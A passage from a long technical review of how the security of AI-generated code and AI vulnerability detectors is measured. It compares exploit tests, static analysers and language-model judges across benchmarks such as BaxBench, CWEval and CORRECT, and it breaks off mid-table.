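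*SeCodePLT* limits the generation context to a function and its callees. Without the callers, a model can't tell which values the rest of the project rules out. The test runs the complete program, so the analysis context is all the code that the attack passes through.

The full collection has about 5,900 samples and covers 44 types of weakness. The sample count overstates the number of different problems, because the developers started from a smaller set of hand-checked examples and had a language model produce up to ten versions of each by rewording the task and renaming things in the code. The Java examples come from a set of programs written to test analysers.

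BaxBench goes further and has models write whole applications. Its 392 tasks span six programming languages, and in each one the model writes a server that other programs contact over a network. The attacks also come over the network, so the application gets credit for a check anywhere in its code. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, attacks succeeded against around half of the applications that passed BaxBench's functional tests. Lunghi and colleagues found broadly similar results for newer models on the benchmark's 84 single-file Python tasks. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 66% of applications passed the functional tests, and attacks succeeded against 41% of those that passed. For Qwen2.5-72B, an older model from Alibaba, the figures were 27% and 61%.

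When the model writes the whole program, there is no need to guess about callers, but there is also no existing project whose permission checks it might overlook or whose bad examples it might copy. *SoK* (2026), which uses both CWEval and BaxBench, lists what real projects add: more dependencies, interfaces specific to one organisation, constraints on deployment and threats that change over time.

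### How often do scanners and exploits agree?

The largest direct comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, whose tasks are set in complete projects. They took the 28,984 generated programs that passed their functional tests and compared the results of an exploit with those of static analysis by CodeQL and another analyser, Joern. They used queries specific to the weakness in each task and counted an alarm only if it involved the newly written code. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

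| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit succeeded | 13,200 | 8,800 | 22,000 |
| Exploit failed | 1,900 | 5,100 | 7,000 |
| Total | 15,100 | 13,900 | 29,000 |

Static analysis and the exploits agreed on 63.2% of the programs. Static analysis flagged 52% of the programs and the exploits broke 76%, so the two would agree 51% of the time even if each picked programs at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved, with 1 being perfect. Here it is (63.2 − 51) ÷ (100 − 51), or 0.25.

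Static analysis had a precision of 87%, but 76% of all the programs were exploitable, so a flag only modestly raised the likelihood that a program was exploitable. Its recall was 60%. The 40% of exploitable programs that it missed included some with bounds checks that were present but off by one. An exploit broke about 63% of the 13,900 programs that static analysis passed (second column of the table), which is the most worrying figure for anyone who relies on scanning.

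The queries did better on the projects' original code, where they missed only 17% of the vulnerable versions. So an analyser's accuracy on known vulnerabilities can be a poor guide to its accuracy on model-written code, because models make mistakes that the query writers hadn't seen.

The choice of evaluation method also changed the conclusions. Yu and colleagues compared ways of choosing project code to show a model, ranking them once by static analysis and once by exploits. The correlation between the rankings was 0.56, which means that roughly one pair of methods in five appeared in opposite order. Yu and colleagues say that a benchmark using only static analysis would have favoured methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns.

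Lunghi and colleagues found even less agreement with faster and simpler analysers. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 57 of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's 166 working applications. Attacks succeeded on 22 of those 57 (39%) and on 46 of the other 109 (42%), so the flagged applications were no more likely to be exploited than the rest. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with functional and security tests, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of any model's working but insecure programs.

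Dai and colleagues tested three analysers and two language models, using human judgement as the reference. The tools assessed programs that Mistral-7B, hardened with SVEN, wrote for the *SeCodePLT* tasks, and the researchers then inspected a random sample by hand. Their published counts add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable. The table shows these results beside the others, with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash representing the models in Lunghi and colleagues' study.

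| Judge | Reference | Programs insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL and Joern (Yu and colleagues) | Exploit | 76% | 87% | 60% |
| Semgrep on BaxBench (Lunghi and colleagues) | Exploit | 41% | 39% | 32% |
| Semgrep and Bandit on SecEvalPlus (Lunghi and colleagues) | Security tests | 62% | 75% | 4% |
| CodeQL (Dai and colleagues) | People | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Bearer (Dai and colleagues) | People | 50% | 60% | 43% |
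| Bandit (Dai and colleagues) | People | 50% | 60% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Dai and colleagues) | People | 50% | 53% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Dai and colleagues) | People | 50% | 50% | 100% |

CodeQL found 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The sample is small, so the true recall could be much higher, but it could hardly be high enough to justify using CodeQL alone, as most earlier studies of hardening had done. The analysers also disagreed on a larger scale. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL reported 99% of the programs as secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%.

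Some of this disagreement is about what counts as insecure. Dai and colleagues' leading example of a flaw that CodeQL missed is a function that runs a backup script. They count it as vulnerable because it runs whatever script it receives without checking for malicious commands. But the task was to run "the provided backup shell script", which is acceptable if only an administrator can choose the script and very dangerous if any visitor to a website can. A human label on the function therefore depends on the same kind of assumption about callers as a scanner's rule.

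Lunghi and colleagues also tested what happens when a scanner both guides a model as it writes code and grades the result. They used RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions. Guidance from a scanner significantly increased the share of working programs with no alerts in all 12 comparisons. A language model acting as an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2 of the 12.

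### What does an exploit test miss?

A program that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. To measure how often this happens, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of each exploit for 40 of their tasks, for instance by changing the encoding of the attack text. The variants succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original exploit. If the same rate held for all the tasks, about 500 of the 7,000 resisting programs would count as exploitable, and every secure pass rate would drop by about a fourteenth, for example from 14% to 13%.

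That is a small correction, but it covers only attacks by the same researchers on the same flaw. Static analysis flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the exploit. Some of those flags are certainly false alarms, and others may point to flaws that none of the attacks triggered. Nobody has checked how many there are of each.

An exploit test also needs an effect that a machine can detect. CWEval's tests check for effects such as a function that doesn't finish within a time limit, an invalid memory access, or data that has changed when it shouldn't have. Some weaknesses produce no such effect. A program that encrypts data with an outdated algorithm works normally, and breaking the encryption could take far longer than any benchmark can run. Weak cryptography was the largest group of Bearer's findings in Dai and colleagues' study, with 200 cases for a single model and hardening technique.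 *SeCodePLT* uses static rules for some weaknesses like this, such as predictable random numbers. A benchmark that relied entirely on exploits would have to leave them out, and models that often use outdated cryptography would look more secure than they are.

### Language models as judges

A language model can assess code for which nobody has written an exploit, and in principle it can reason about a missing check. But the two models that Dai and colleagues tried in this role were close to useless. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42 programs, so it had perfect recall but didn't distinguish secure code from insecure code. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 38, and in one case it reported that a program leaked sensitive information through its log, though the program didn't write one.

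Lunghi and colleagues had better results using a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to judge the RiskyPy programs. They defined a program as secure if it had no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. To check the model's judgments, two software engineers independently labelled 50 of the programs using the same definition. The model agreed with one engineer on 74% of these programs and with the other on 72%.

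The two engineers agreed on only 66% of the 50 programs. The first labelled 30 programs (60%) secure and the second only 17 (34%), and the second was stricter in 15 of their 17 disagreements. On the 33 programs where the engineers agreed, the model gave the same answer for 28 (85%).

So the model was about as reliable as an experienced engineer, but that result reflects the difficulty of the question as much as the model's ability. Under the definition, whether someone could exploit a program "in the context of the task" depends on who would run it and where its inputs would come from, which a short task description rarely covers. The engineers may have differed mainly in what they assumed about these details, although Lunghi and colleagues describe the difference only as one of strictness.

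If that is the cause, giving the judge more of the surrounding program should improve agreement. Neither study tested this, since both gave their judges short, self-contained programs. There appears to be no published experiment that varies how much surrounding code a model sees when judging a fixed set of generated programs. The closest evidence comes from detectors working on existing code. Until someone runs such an experiment, the 85% agreement on RiskyPy is a reason to trust model judges on small Python programs with a clear purpose, but it is weak evidence of how well they would judge a function from the middle of a large project, where they would need to know much more.

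### The Kabanov study

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov published a comparison of four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checkmarx, which sells software for finding security flaws, commissioned and paid for the work. According to Checkmarx's page *The Weather Report*, Kabanov's research organisation of the same name kept full control over the choice of models and benchmarks, the analysis and the conclusions.

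Kabanov reran two published benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes, the second of which places models inside open-source projects with real historical vulnerabilities. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time. The figures for secure code were 24% to 36%, but the two accounts of the study define them differently. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives them as the share of all answers that were both working and secure, while Checkmarx gives them as the share of working code that was secure.

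Most of the working code was insecure on either reading, and the difference between the two readings is fairly small. For a model with a functional pass rate of 90%, a figure of 30% would mean a secure pass rate of 30% on Lagonsin's reading and 27% on Checkmarx's. Lagonsin also reports that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the flaw, which fits Checkmarx's reading slightly better.

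The functional figures probably come from SusVibes, because CyberSecEval as Meta published it doesn't run the code. If the security figures also come from SusVibes, they describe models working in complete projects, and it makes sense that they are much worse than the CWEval results for models of similar age. Gemini 3.1 Pro is in both studies, and about 70% of its working programs passed the security tests on CWEval, where the functions are short and the specifications complete.

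Kabanov also tried several ways to improve the results. A general instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Setting the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the model first write a threat model, an analysis of who might attack the code and how, raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to 43–49%. A separate security review of the finished code brought that share to 47–56% but used four to five times as much computing.

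In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model named the right defence in its threat model and then wrote code without it. A Checkmarx executive concluded that the models have "an execution gap" rather than a lack of knowledge. The cases support that explanation for some of the failures. The result for the general instruction is also consistent with it, since a reminder that security matters adds little if the model can already name the defence. But even with both the threat model and the review, about half the tasks still had no working and secure answer. The audited cases are too few to show how many of these failures came from leaving out a defence the model could name, and how many from a project rule it was never given.

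## Can a vulnerability be recognised from one function alone?

Most research on automatic vulnerability detection assumes that one function is enough to recognise a vulnerability. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published from 2020 to 2024 in leading software engineering and security journals and conferences. In 88% of them, the detector receives a single function and classifies it as vulnerable or not. The detector judges a whole file, program, commit or repository in only 10 papers.

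Risse and colleagues then examined whether it is possible to tell from a function alone if it is vulnerable, in a paper that won an award at a 2025 software testing conference. Their result also matters for benchmarks of generated code, because a judge that receives only the new function has to make the same decision.

### What 300 functions depend on

The researchers randomly drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. The datasets consist mainly of C code from open-source projects, and their creators had given that label to any function that a security patch changed. Two security researchers independently read each function with its patch and any CVE report, and spent more than 150 hours on the task. They first decided whether the function was really the source of a vulnerability.

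Of the 300 functions labelled vulnerable, only 151 actually were, 146 were mislabelled, and the researchers could not decide on three. In about half of the mislabelled cases, the patch had changed the function only to fit a repair made elsewhere, for example by passing an extra argument to the repaired function. The rest were mislabelled because the patch had nothing to do with security or because it made only incidental edits to the function, such as new comments.

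For the 151 real cases, the researchers asked whether someone could identify the vulnerability from the function's code alone. The answer was no every time. The shares in this table are ranges because they differ between the datasets:

| What the verdict depends on | Share of vulnerable functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other functions that it calls | 43–52% | A copy overflows its memory only if a lookup function can return certain values |
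| Arguments that callers pass | 40–47% | The program crashes only if a caller can pass a null pointer, an address that points to nothing |
| Global variables and build settings | 2–10% | A build setting determines whether an image library uses a buffer that may be too small |
| Type declarations | 0–3% | The size of a menu item determines whether a multiplication overflows |
| The machine it runs on | 0–3% | A particular file has to exist in a directory |

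Because none of the 151 was self-contained, the true share of self-contained vulnerabilities in these datasets is probably below 2%, at least by the researchers' standard. That standard is strict because it requires certainty. An experienced reviewer who sees a function copy text with no length check would suspect that it is vulnerable and would often be right, but could not be sure, since every caller might check the length first. The two researchers agreed on 98% of the functions at this step, which shows that they applied the standard consistently but not that it is the right standard.

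They also took 90 functions labelled secure and, for 82 of them, managed to invent a reasonable surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable. One of these functions, from the web cache Varnish, crashes if a caller gives it a null pointer. This is weaker evidence than the 151 cases, because many C functions crash if they receive a bad pointer, and people can disagree about which callers are reasonable. But it is enough to rule out flagging every function that some caller could misuse. A detector that did this would catch nearly all the vulnerable functions, but would also flag 91% of the secure ones.

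### Top scores from counting words

If functions rarely contain enough information, the high scores of published detectors need another explanation. The best detector for BigVul had an F1 of 96%. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word occurred in a function. It reached an F1 of 86%, and training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

Word counts leave out the order of the code, which often determines whether it is safe. Here are two invented fragments:

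```
if (n == 0) return -1;
average = total / n;
```

```
average = total / n;
if (n == 0) return -1;
```

The fragment that checks before dividing is safe, and the one that divides before checking crashes when n is zero. Both contain the same words the same number of times, so the classifier can't tell them apart. It can still learn which words are more common in functions labelled vulnerable, such as names from a part of a project that needed many patches. A test score is evidence of a skill only if something without the skill would score much lower. On BigVul, the classifier came within 10 points of the best detector, even though it can't tell whether a check is in the right place.

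Risse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the leading detectors rely on the same shortcuts. The results for the other datasets are also more mixed. The next table adds two reference points calculated from the published figures: the F1 of a detector that flags everything, and the F1 a perfect detector would get if label errors were as common as in the samples of 100.

| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Flags everything | Word counts | Leading detector | Perfect detector |
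|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 9% | 86% | 96% | 56% |
| Devign | 47.9% | 65% | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 10% | 11% | 48% | 79% |

The last column is low for BigVul because only 39 of the 100 functions labelled vulnerable were actually vulnerable. A detector that flagged exactly those 39 would have 100% precision but only 39% recall against the labels, which gives an F1 of 56%. The leading detector scored 96%, so it must have learned to reproduce the wrong labels as well as the right ones. This would make its score uninformative even without the word-count result.

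On Devign, the leading detector was only 3 points better than one that flags everything. DiverseVul is the exception, because word counts were almost useless there and so can't explain the leading detector's 48%. It may rely on subtler shortcuts, or it may have some real ability to identify functions that are likely to be vulnerable.

### Are some flaws visible locally?

Other researchers have found that a fair number of vulnerabilities can be recognised without outside code. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 assess 138 vulnerable functions. It classified 99 of them (72%) as requiring evidence from outside the function, leaving 28% that could be judged from the function alone. Risse and colleagues found no such functions in their random sample of 151, which would be almost impossible if 28% of the functions in their datasets were like this. The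 two studies must therefore have used different standards or very different functions.

The standard probably explains much of the gap. Claude received a summary of the confirmed defect along with each function, and a flaw is much easier to see for someone who already knows what it is. The 28% therefore probably overestimates what a detector could recognise without help. Where outside evidence was necessary, it was most often inside a called function (60%), while checks by callers accounted for 19%.

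In *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) traced 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and found that only 24% spanned several functions. This seems to support local detection even more strongly, but they counted a vulnerability as spanning functions only if the patch changed one function and the failure occurred in another. The Split function from TensorFlow Lite would count as local by this definition, because the division and its repair are in the same function, even though the zero comes from outside. For the same reason, excluding patches that touch several functions from a dataset doesn't solve the problem. PrimeVul does this, and *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives examples of vulnerabilities that still depend on code elsewhere.

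Some flaws are visible in one function. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows a small program that uses the C function `gets` to read a line of input into a 10-character buffer. `gets` cannot limit how much it reads, so no check in the program can stop a user from typing more than the buffer can hold. Such programs come from hacking competitions, where a vulnerability often appears within a single function. GPT-4 did well on them, but all 16 language models tested did poorly on single functions from real software. The competition programs are also shorter and simpler, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing code.

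The share of flaws that can be recognised from one function alone must also depend on the language and the type of flaw. Risse and colleagues studied mostly C code and often found memory errors, where safety depends on sizes and pointers that come from outside the function. A Python function that encrypts data with an outdated algorithm is easier to judge. It would therefore be a mistake to apply "none in 151" to every benchmark of generated code, particularly those with many tasks like the Python example.

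### Checking the reason as well as the label

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that language models had done badly in earlier tests because they lacked the code they needed. One of their examples is CVE-2017-7875, a vulnerability in a function that assembles a message from short pieces. The function kept the total length in a variable that couldn't hold a number above 65,535. With a longer message, the count started again from a small number, so the function reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The patch replaced the variable with a larger one.

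GPT-4o received the patched function alone and reported that it was still vulnerable because `erealloc`, the function that reserves the memory, might return a null pointer on failure. C's standard `realloc` does that, but this project's `erealloc` ends the program instead, so the danger doesn't exist. The model's answer was reasonable given the code it had, but a conventional benchmark would count it as an error.

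A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Given the original function and the code of `erealloc`, GPT-4o correctly answered "vulnerable", but the reason it gave was that the incoming text might be too short, and it missed the actual flaw. A conventional benchmark would still give it full credit.

Li, Xu and colleagues designed the CORRECT evaluation framework to address both problems. They collected 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from 364 projects, and built a graph of the surrounding code that records its structure, the order in which it runs and how data moves through it. Starting from the lines involved in the vulnerability, they followed the graph to gather the functions the target calls, the functions those call in turn, and the relevant type declarations, macros and global variables. They left out standard library functions, which a model should already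 know, and statements unrelated to the vulnerability. The functions average about 1,600 tokens and the added context about 13,200.

The researchers mark the relevant lines and parameters and tell the model to consider only those, instead of including callers in the context. This discourages the model from speculating about bad values elsewhere.

The model under test explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. GPT-4o then compares the explanation with the CVE description, the patch and the developers' note on the patch. Scoring works as follows:

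| Version shown | Verdict | Reason given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Includes the known flaw | Correct |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Only other problems | Missed flaw |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Any | Missed flaw |
| Patched | Safe | Any | Correct |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Repeats the flaw that the patch fixed | False alarm |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Only other problems | Lenient mode: correct. Strict mode: the model tries again, up to four times |

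In strict mode, the researchers tell the model to ignore the unrelated problem and look again, so that this suspicion doesn't hide its judgement of the patch. They checked 99 of GPT-4o's assessments by hand and agreed with 91.

### Which beliefs changed?

Li, Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs and compared the results with three common beliefs about language models as detectors. The right-hand column shows the strict mode.

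| Earlier belief | Function alone, only the label checked | With context, reason also checked |
|---|---|---|
| Models do little better than guessing | Accuracy of 50–55% for most models | 67% for DeepSeek-R1, about 60% for smaller models |
| Models can't tell patched code from vulnerable code | Precision of 50–55% for nearly all models | Close to 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Larger models do no better | A model with 8 billion parameters matched DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion | Results improve clearly with size |

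DeepSeek-R1 also had a paired accuracy of 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models flagged both versions in only about 10% of pairs. To find out why false alarms remained, the researchers read 37 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed about a patched function. In 8 of them, the incorrect model missed the patch. In the other 29, it identified the patch but wrongly classed the repair as inadequate.

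Despite these improvements, even the best models still missed about half of the known flaws (recall was about 50%). The best F1 was 71% for calculation errors and 61% for access control. Whether access control is correct often depends on who is allowed to do something, which may not be clear from called functions and type declarations.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of context. The context-rich prompt names the correct CWE and marks the suspicious lines, which a detector in ordinary use would have to find for itself. The scoring rule changed as well, and that alone can raise precision. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 vulnerable functions and 50 of their patched versions, for a precision of 60 ÷ 110, or 55%. If 45 of the 60 explanations include the known flaw, and only 15 of the 50 repeat the flaw that the patch fixed, the lenient rule gives a precision of 45 ÷ (45 + 15),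 or 75%, even though the detector has seen no additional code and given the same answers.

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested the models with context and conventional scoring, but they base their main conclusions on the two ends of the comparison. Their results are good evidence that earlier tests underestimated these models, but much weaker evidence of how much of the underestimate came from missing code.

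Newer models still do badly when given single functions. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models on six collections of pairs and found paired accuracies between 6% and 25%. On the largest collection, Grok 4.3 reached 25%, Claude Opus 4.8 18% and GPT-5.2 11%. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 there, at 67%, but it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and a detector that flags everything would also get 67%. Across all combinations of model and collection, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions and had almost no relationship with paired accuracy.

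Missing context can't fully explain these results, because a function's text does contain clues. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of open models as they processed each function. On pairs of similar length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time, while the models' own verdicts did so 50–57% of the time. It relied mostly on the code that a patch adds, such as a new check. That is enough to rank two versions of the same function, but deciding whether a single function is vulnerable also requires knowing whether it needed the check.

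### Reporting the condition instead of a verdict

Risse and colleagues suggest letting a detector abstain when a function doesn't contain enough information. By their own standard, it would have to abstain on all 151 vulnerable functions. A detector would be more useful if it reported the condition under which the code is vulnerable, such as "if a caller passes zero", so that someone could check it against the rest of the project.

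Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tried to recognise vulnerabilities from one function alone with a method called CREED. CREED uses a single prompt to have a language model list what a function does, infer what its developer assumed, and judge whether each assumption is reasonable. The model then works out what would make an assumption false and reports possible vulnerabilities and the conditions under which they would occur.

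In one case, a sign-in function returns the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password. The developer presumably assumed that this would stop an attacker from finding out who has an account. But the function performs a password calculation only if the account exists, so the two errors can take different amounts of time. CREED reported that the assumption fails if the difference is large enough to measure. This flaw is recorded as CVE-2026-25222.

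Liu and Böhme tested CREED with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 functions containing recent CVEs, in 10 programming languages. They counted a flaw as found only if an explanation matched the known cause. CREED found 39 of the 50, compared with 34 for the same model with thinking mode and a more general prompt. It produced 310 findings, or 7.9 for every known flaw it found, compared with 11.3 for the general prompt. For 33 of the 50 functions, it reported the known flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one.

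Liu and Böhme inspected the first finding for each of the 50 functions and confirmed 37. Of these, 23 were the known flaw and 14 were other vulnerabilities, 11 of which developers had already patched. The remaining 13 were false alarms. In 10 of those, CREED had worked out the condition correctly, but a caller or a called function already prevented it. Conditional findings therefore show what information is missing, but somebody still has to look it up before counting a vulnerability.

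Liu and Böhme consider flaws that come from an unreasonable assumption to be independent of context. Their example is a function that cancels a payment after checking that the user belongs to the right website, but not that the payment belongs to the user. The function is certainly vulnerable if users' requests reach it directly, but it would be safe if its caller had already confirmed that the user owned the payment. Whether the function is vulnerable therefore still depends on an assumption about the rest of the program.

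### Judging a generated function on its own

When a benchmark gives its judge only the generated function, the judge must guess about everything else. A judge that flags only what is certain from the function would pass all 151 of the vulnerable functions that Risse and colleagues identified, while one that flags whatever some caller could misuse would fail about nine in ten of the secure ones. Judges in practice fall between these extremes, and benchmarks seldom specify where.

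A judge can mark secure code as vulnerable when the code that protects it is missing from the judge's input. Suppose a model extends the message program from CVE-2017-7875 and calls `erealloc` without checking for a null pointer. That is correct in this project, but a judge without the definition of `erealloc` may report a flaw, just as GPT-4o did. Such false alarms are likely to become more common as the generation context grows, so a benchmark could rate models as less secure with extra context even when their code is just as safe.

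A benchmark can pass insecure code when its judge doesn't see the surrounding code that reveals the flaw. *VULPO* (2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, in which a function in the Linux kernel calls a helper to create a string and uses the result without checking it. The helper can return a null pointer if memory runs out, but its declaration doesn't show this. Models such as Qwen3-4B consistently labelled the calling function safe when they were shown it alone. A generated function with the same omission could easily pass such a judge, and a model that added the check would get no credit for it.

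False alarms lower the scores of models that follow a project's conventions, and missed flaws raise the scores of models that ignore how the project's helper functions behave. These errors can therefore distort the ranking of models even where they cancel out on average.

CORRECT and CREED check the judge's reasons by comparing them with the record of a known vulnerability. This is harder for generated code, because newly written code has no such record. The method could work for tasks that ask a model to rewrite a function with a known CVE, but it would cover only that flaw, and the new version may contain a different one.

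CWEval states in the task where the inputs come from, which removes much of the guesswork about callers. This would address the 40–47% of cases in Risse and colleagues' sample that depended on arguments. Another 43–52% depended on what the functions being called do. A short, self-contained task avoids most of that dependence by using only standard libraries, whose behaviour the judge can know in advance. For a function from a real project, the judge would also need the code of the project's own helpers.

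## Does showing a detector related code improve detection?

Studies disagree on whether related code helps detectors, though it should help if a function alone is rarely enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Several research groups have given detectors the same functions with and without related code, usually callers and callees. Some found improvements of ten points or more, while others found that the detectors got worse. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the added code, and some comes from test sets that can't distinguish a worse detector from one that raises fewer alarms.

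### Relevant code and retrieved code

In *VulEval*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2024) made one of the first large comparisons, using detectors that are now outdated. They collected 232,239 C and C++ functions, along with 347,533 callers and callees. They classed a caller or callee as relevant to a vulnerability if a security patch had changed it, and only 9,538 (2.7%) met this criterion.

Each detector judged each function alone, then with the relevant callers and callees, and then with callers and callees that a search method picked because their text resembled the function's. The first six detectors in the table are small models that the researchers trained on older vulnerabilities and tested on newer ones. The last two are general language models. The figures are F1 scores.

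| Detector | Function alone | Relevant code added | Retrieved code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.7% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| CodeT5 | 8.2% | 13.8% | 8.6% |
| UniXcoder | 6.3% | 11.7% | 9.9% |
| PILOT | 8.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| LineVul | 4.8% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| PDBERT | 9.2% | 19.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.2% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.3% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

About 4% of the test functions were vulnerable, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 8%. Most of the detectors did no better than that when given only the function. Relevant code improved every detector in the table except LLaMA-13B. Retrieved code helped some detectors and hurt others, including PDBERT, which had gained the most from relevant code. When the researchers split the data randomly instead of by date, relevant code improved five of the six trained models, and retrieved code made five of the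 six worse.

The search method was only modestly better than chance. Its first pick was relevant 68% of the time, compared with 55% for a random pick. (These rates presumably leave out the many functions with no relevant callers or callees, or random picks would rarely succeed.)

The results for relevant code are probably too favourable, because Wen and colleagues identified that code from the patch, which doesn't exist yet when a detector is looking for an unknown flaw. A function whose callers or callees a security patch changed may also be more likely to be vulnerable itself, so the presence of added code could indicate a vulnerability regardless of what the code contains. But later work supports the contrast between the last two columns. Related code can help if someone already knows which parts matter, but finding those parts automatically is difficult.

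### Raw code, selected code and reasoning

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* reports a similar comparison on three datasets with more reliable labels: PrimeVul, TitanVul and CleanVul. Half the functions in each are vulnerable, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The researchers trained CodeBERT and UniXcoder on single functions, and then on functions followed by the raw code of their callers, callees and global variables. Accuracy fell for both models on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. For example, UniXcoder's accuracy on PrimeVul fell from 56.65% to 54.22%.

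The added code had little chance to help in this experiment because UniXcoder can process only 1,024 tokens, including both the function and its related code. The functions in these datasets have an average of eight callees, and a 50-line function takes about 640 tokens, so there was often no room for even one complete related function.

The code that did fit also often lacked the information needed to detect the vulnerability. In CVE-2018-5814, for example, a short Linux function releases a lock belonging to whatever structure it receives. The function looks harmless, but an error-handling path elsewhere can pass it a null pointer, which crashes the system. A detector can see this only in the function's callers, and the datasets contain nine times as many callees as callers.

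The decline in accuracy would have looked smaller if measured by F1. With raw context, CodeBERT's accuracy on PrimeVul fell slightly, but its F1 rose from 56% to 60% because it flagged more functions, both vulnerable and safe.

The researchers then built a system called CPRVul that chooses the context more carefully. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each caller, callee and global variable. A caller's profile might note that it passes on unchecked data from a network. GPT-4.1 then scores each item for relevance to the target function, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit.

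In the second stage, GPT-4.1 writes explanations of why each training function is vulnerable or safe, with access to the patch, the CVE description and the developers' commit message. The researchers then train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on these explanations. During testing, the trained detector receives only the target function and its selected context, so the extra information given to GPT-4.1 can't reveal the answer.

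CPRVul reached an accuracy of 67.78% on PrimeVul, 11 points above UniXcoder with the function alone. The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out where the gain came from:

| Detector and input | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, function alone | 56.7% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| UniXcoder, raw related code | 54.2% | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| UniXcoder, selected context | 55.3% | 62.9% | 54.8% |
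| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, selected context but no reasoning stage | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reasoning stage but no selected context | 65.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, both (CPRVul) | 67.8% | 73.8% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain came from the training in reasoning. Without it, the much larger Qwen model did little better than guessing, even with selected context. Removing the selection stage lowered performance by only 1.6 to 2.4 points. This drop reflects the benefit of choosing the code well if the reduced system still received raw related code. If the system received only the function, the drop reflects the benefit of context as a whole, which would then account for about a fifth of the improvement on PrimeVul.

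The rise from 56.65% to 67.78% is weak evidence that context helps, because the model and its training also changed. The selected context did not help UniXcoder, and it made CodeBERT flag far less code. CodeBERT's recall on PrimeVul dropped from 63% to 27%, whereas raw context had raised it to 73%.

### When every test case is vulnerable

Results from small trained models with short inputs are a poor guide to how current language models use context. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini) on 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. Each model received the function alone, with its direct callees, and with its direct callers, where these were available.

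They illustrate the need for context with CVE-2016-10129, a flaw in libgit2, a library that lets programs use the version control system Git. One function reads a packet of data that has arrived from a server, and another uses the result. In simplified form:

```
parse_line(head, line):
    if the packet is empty:
        *head = NULL
        return 0
```

```
add_push_report(line):
    error = parse_line(&pkt, line)
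    if error < 0: stop
    if pkt->type is an error packet: ...
```

A return value of 0 means success. If a server sends an empty packet, the first function reports success but supplies a null pointer instead of a packet. The second function checks for an error, finds none, and tries to read the type of a packet that doesn't exist, so the program crashes.

Neither function looks wrong by itself. Supplying a null pointer for an empty packet is reasonable if the callers expect it, and using a result after checking for errors is normally good practice. A detector needs to see the caller to judge the first function and the callee to judge the second. An experiment that adds only callers, or only callees, will therefore supply the code the detector needs in some cases and unhelpful code in others.

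Lira and colleagues compared the conditions on the same functions. The table shows the share of functions that each model called vulnerable.

| Model | Alone | With callees | Functions | Alone | With callers | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
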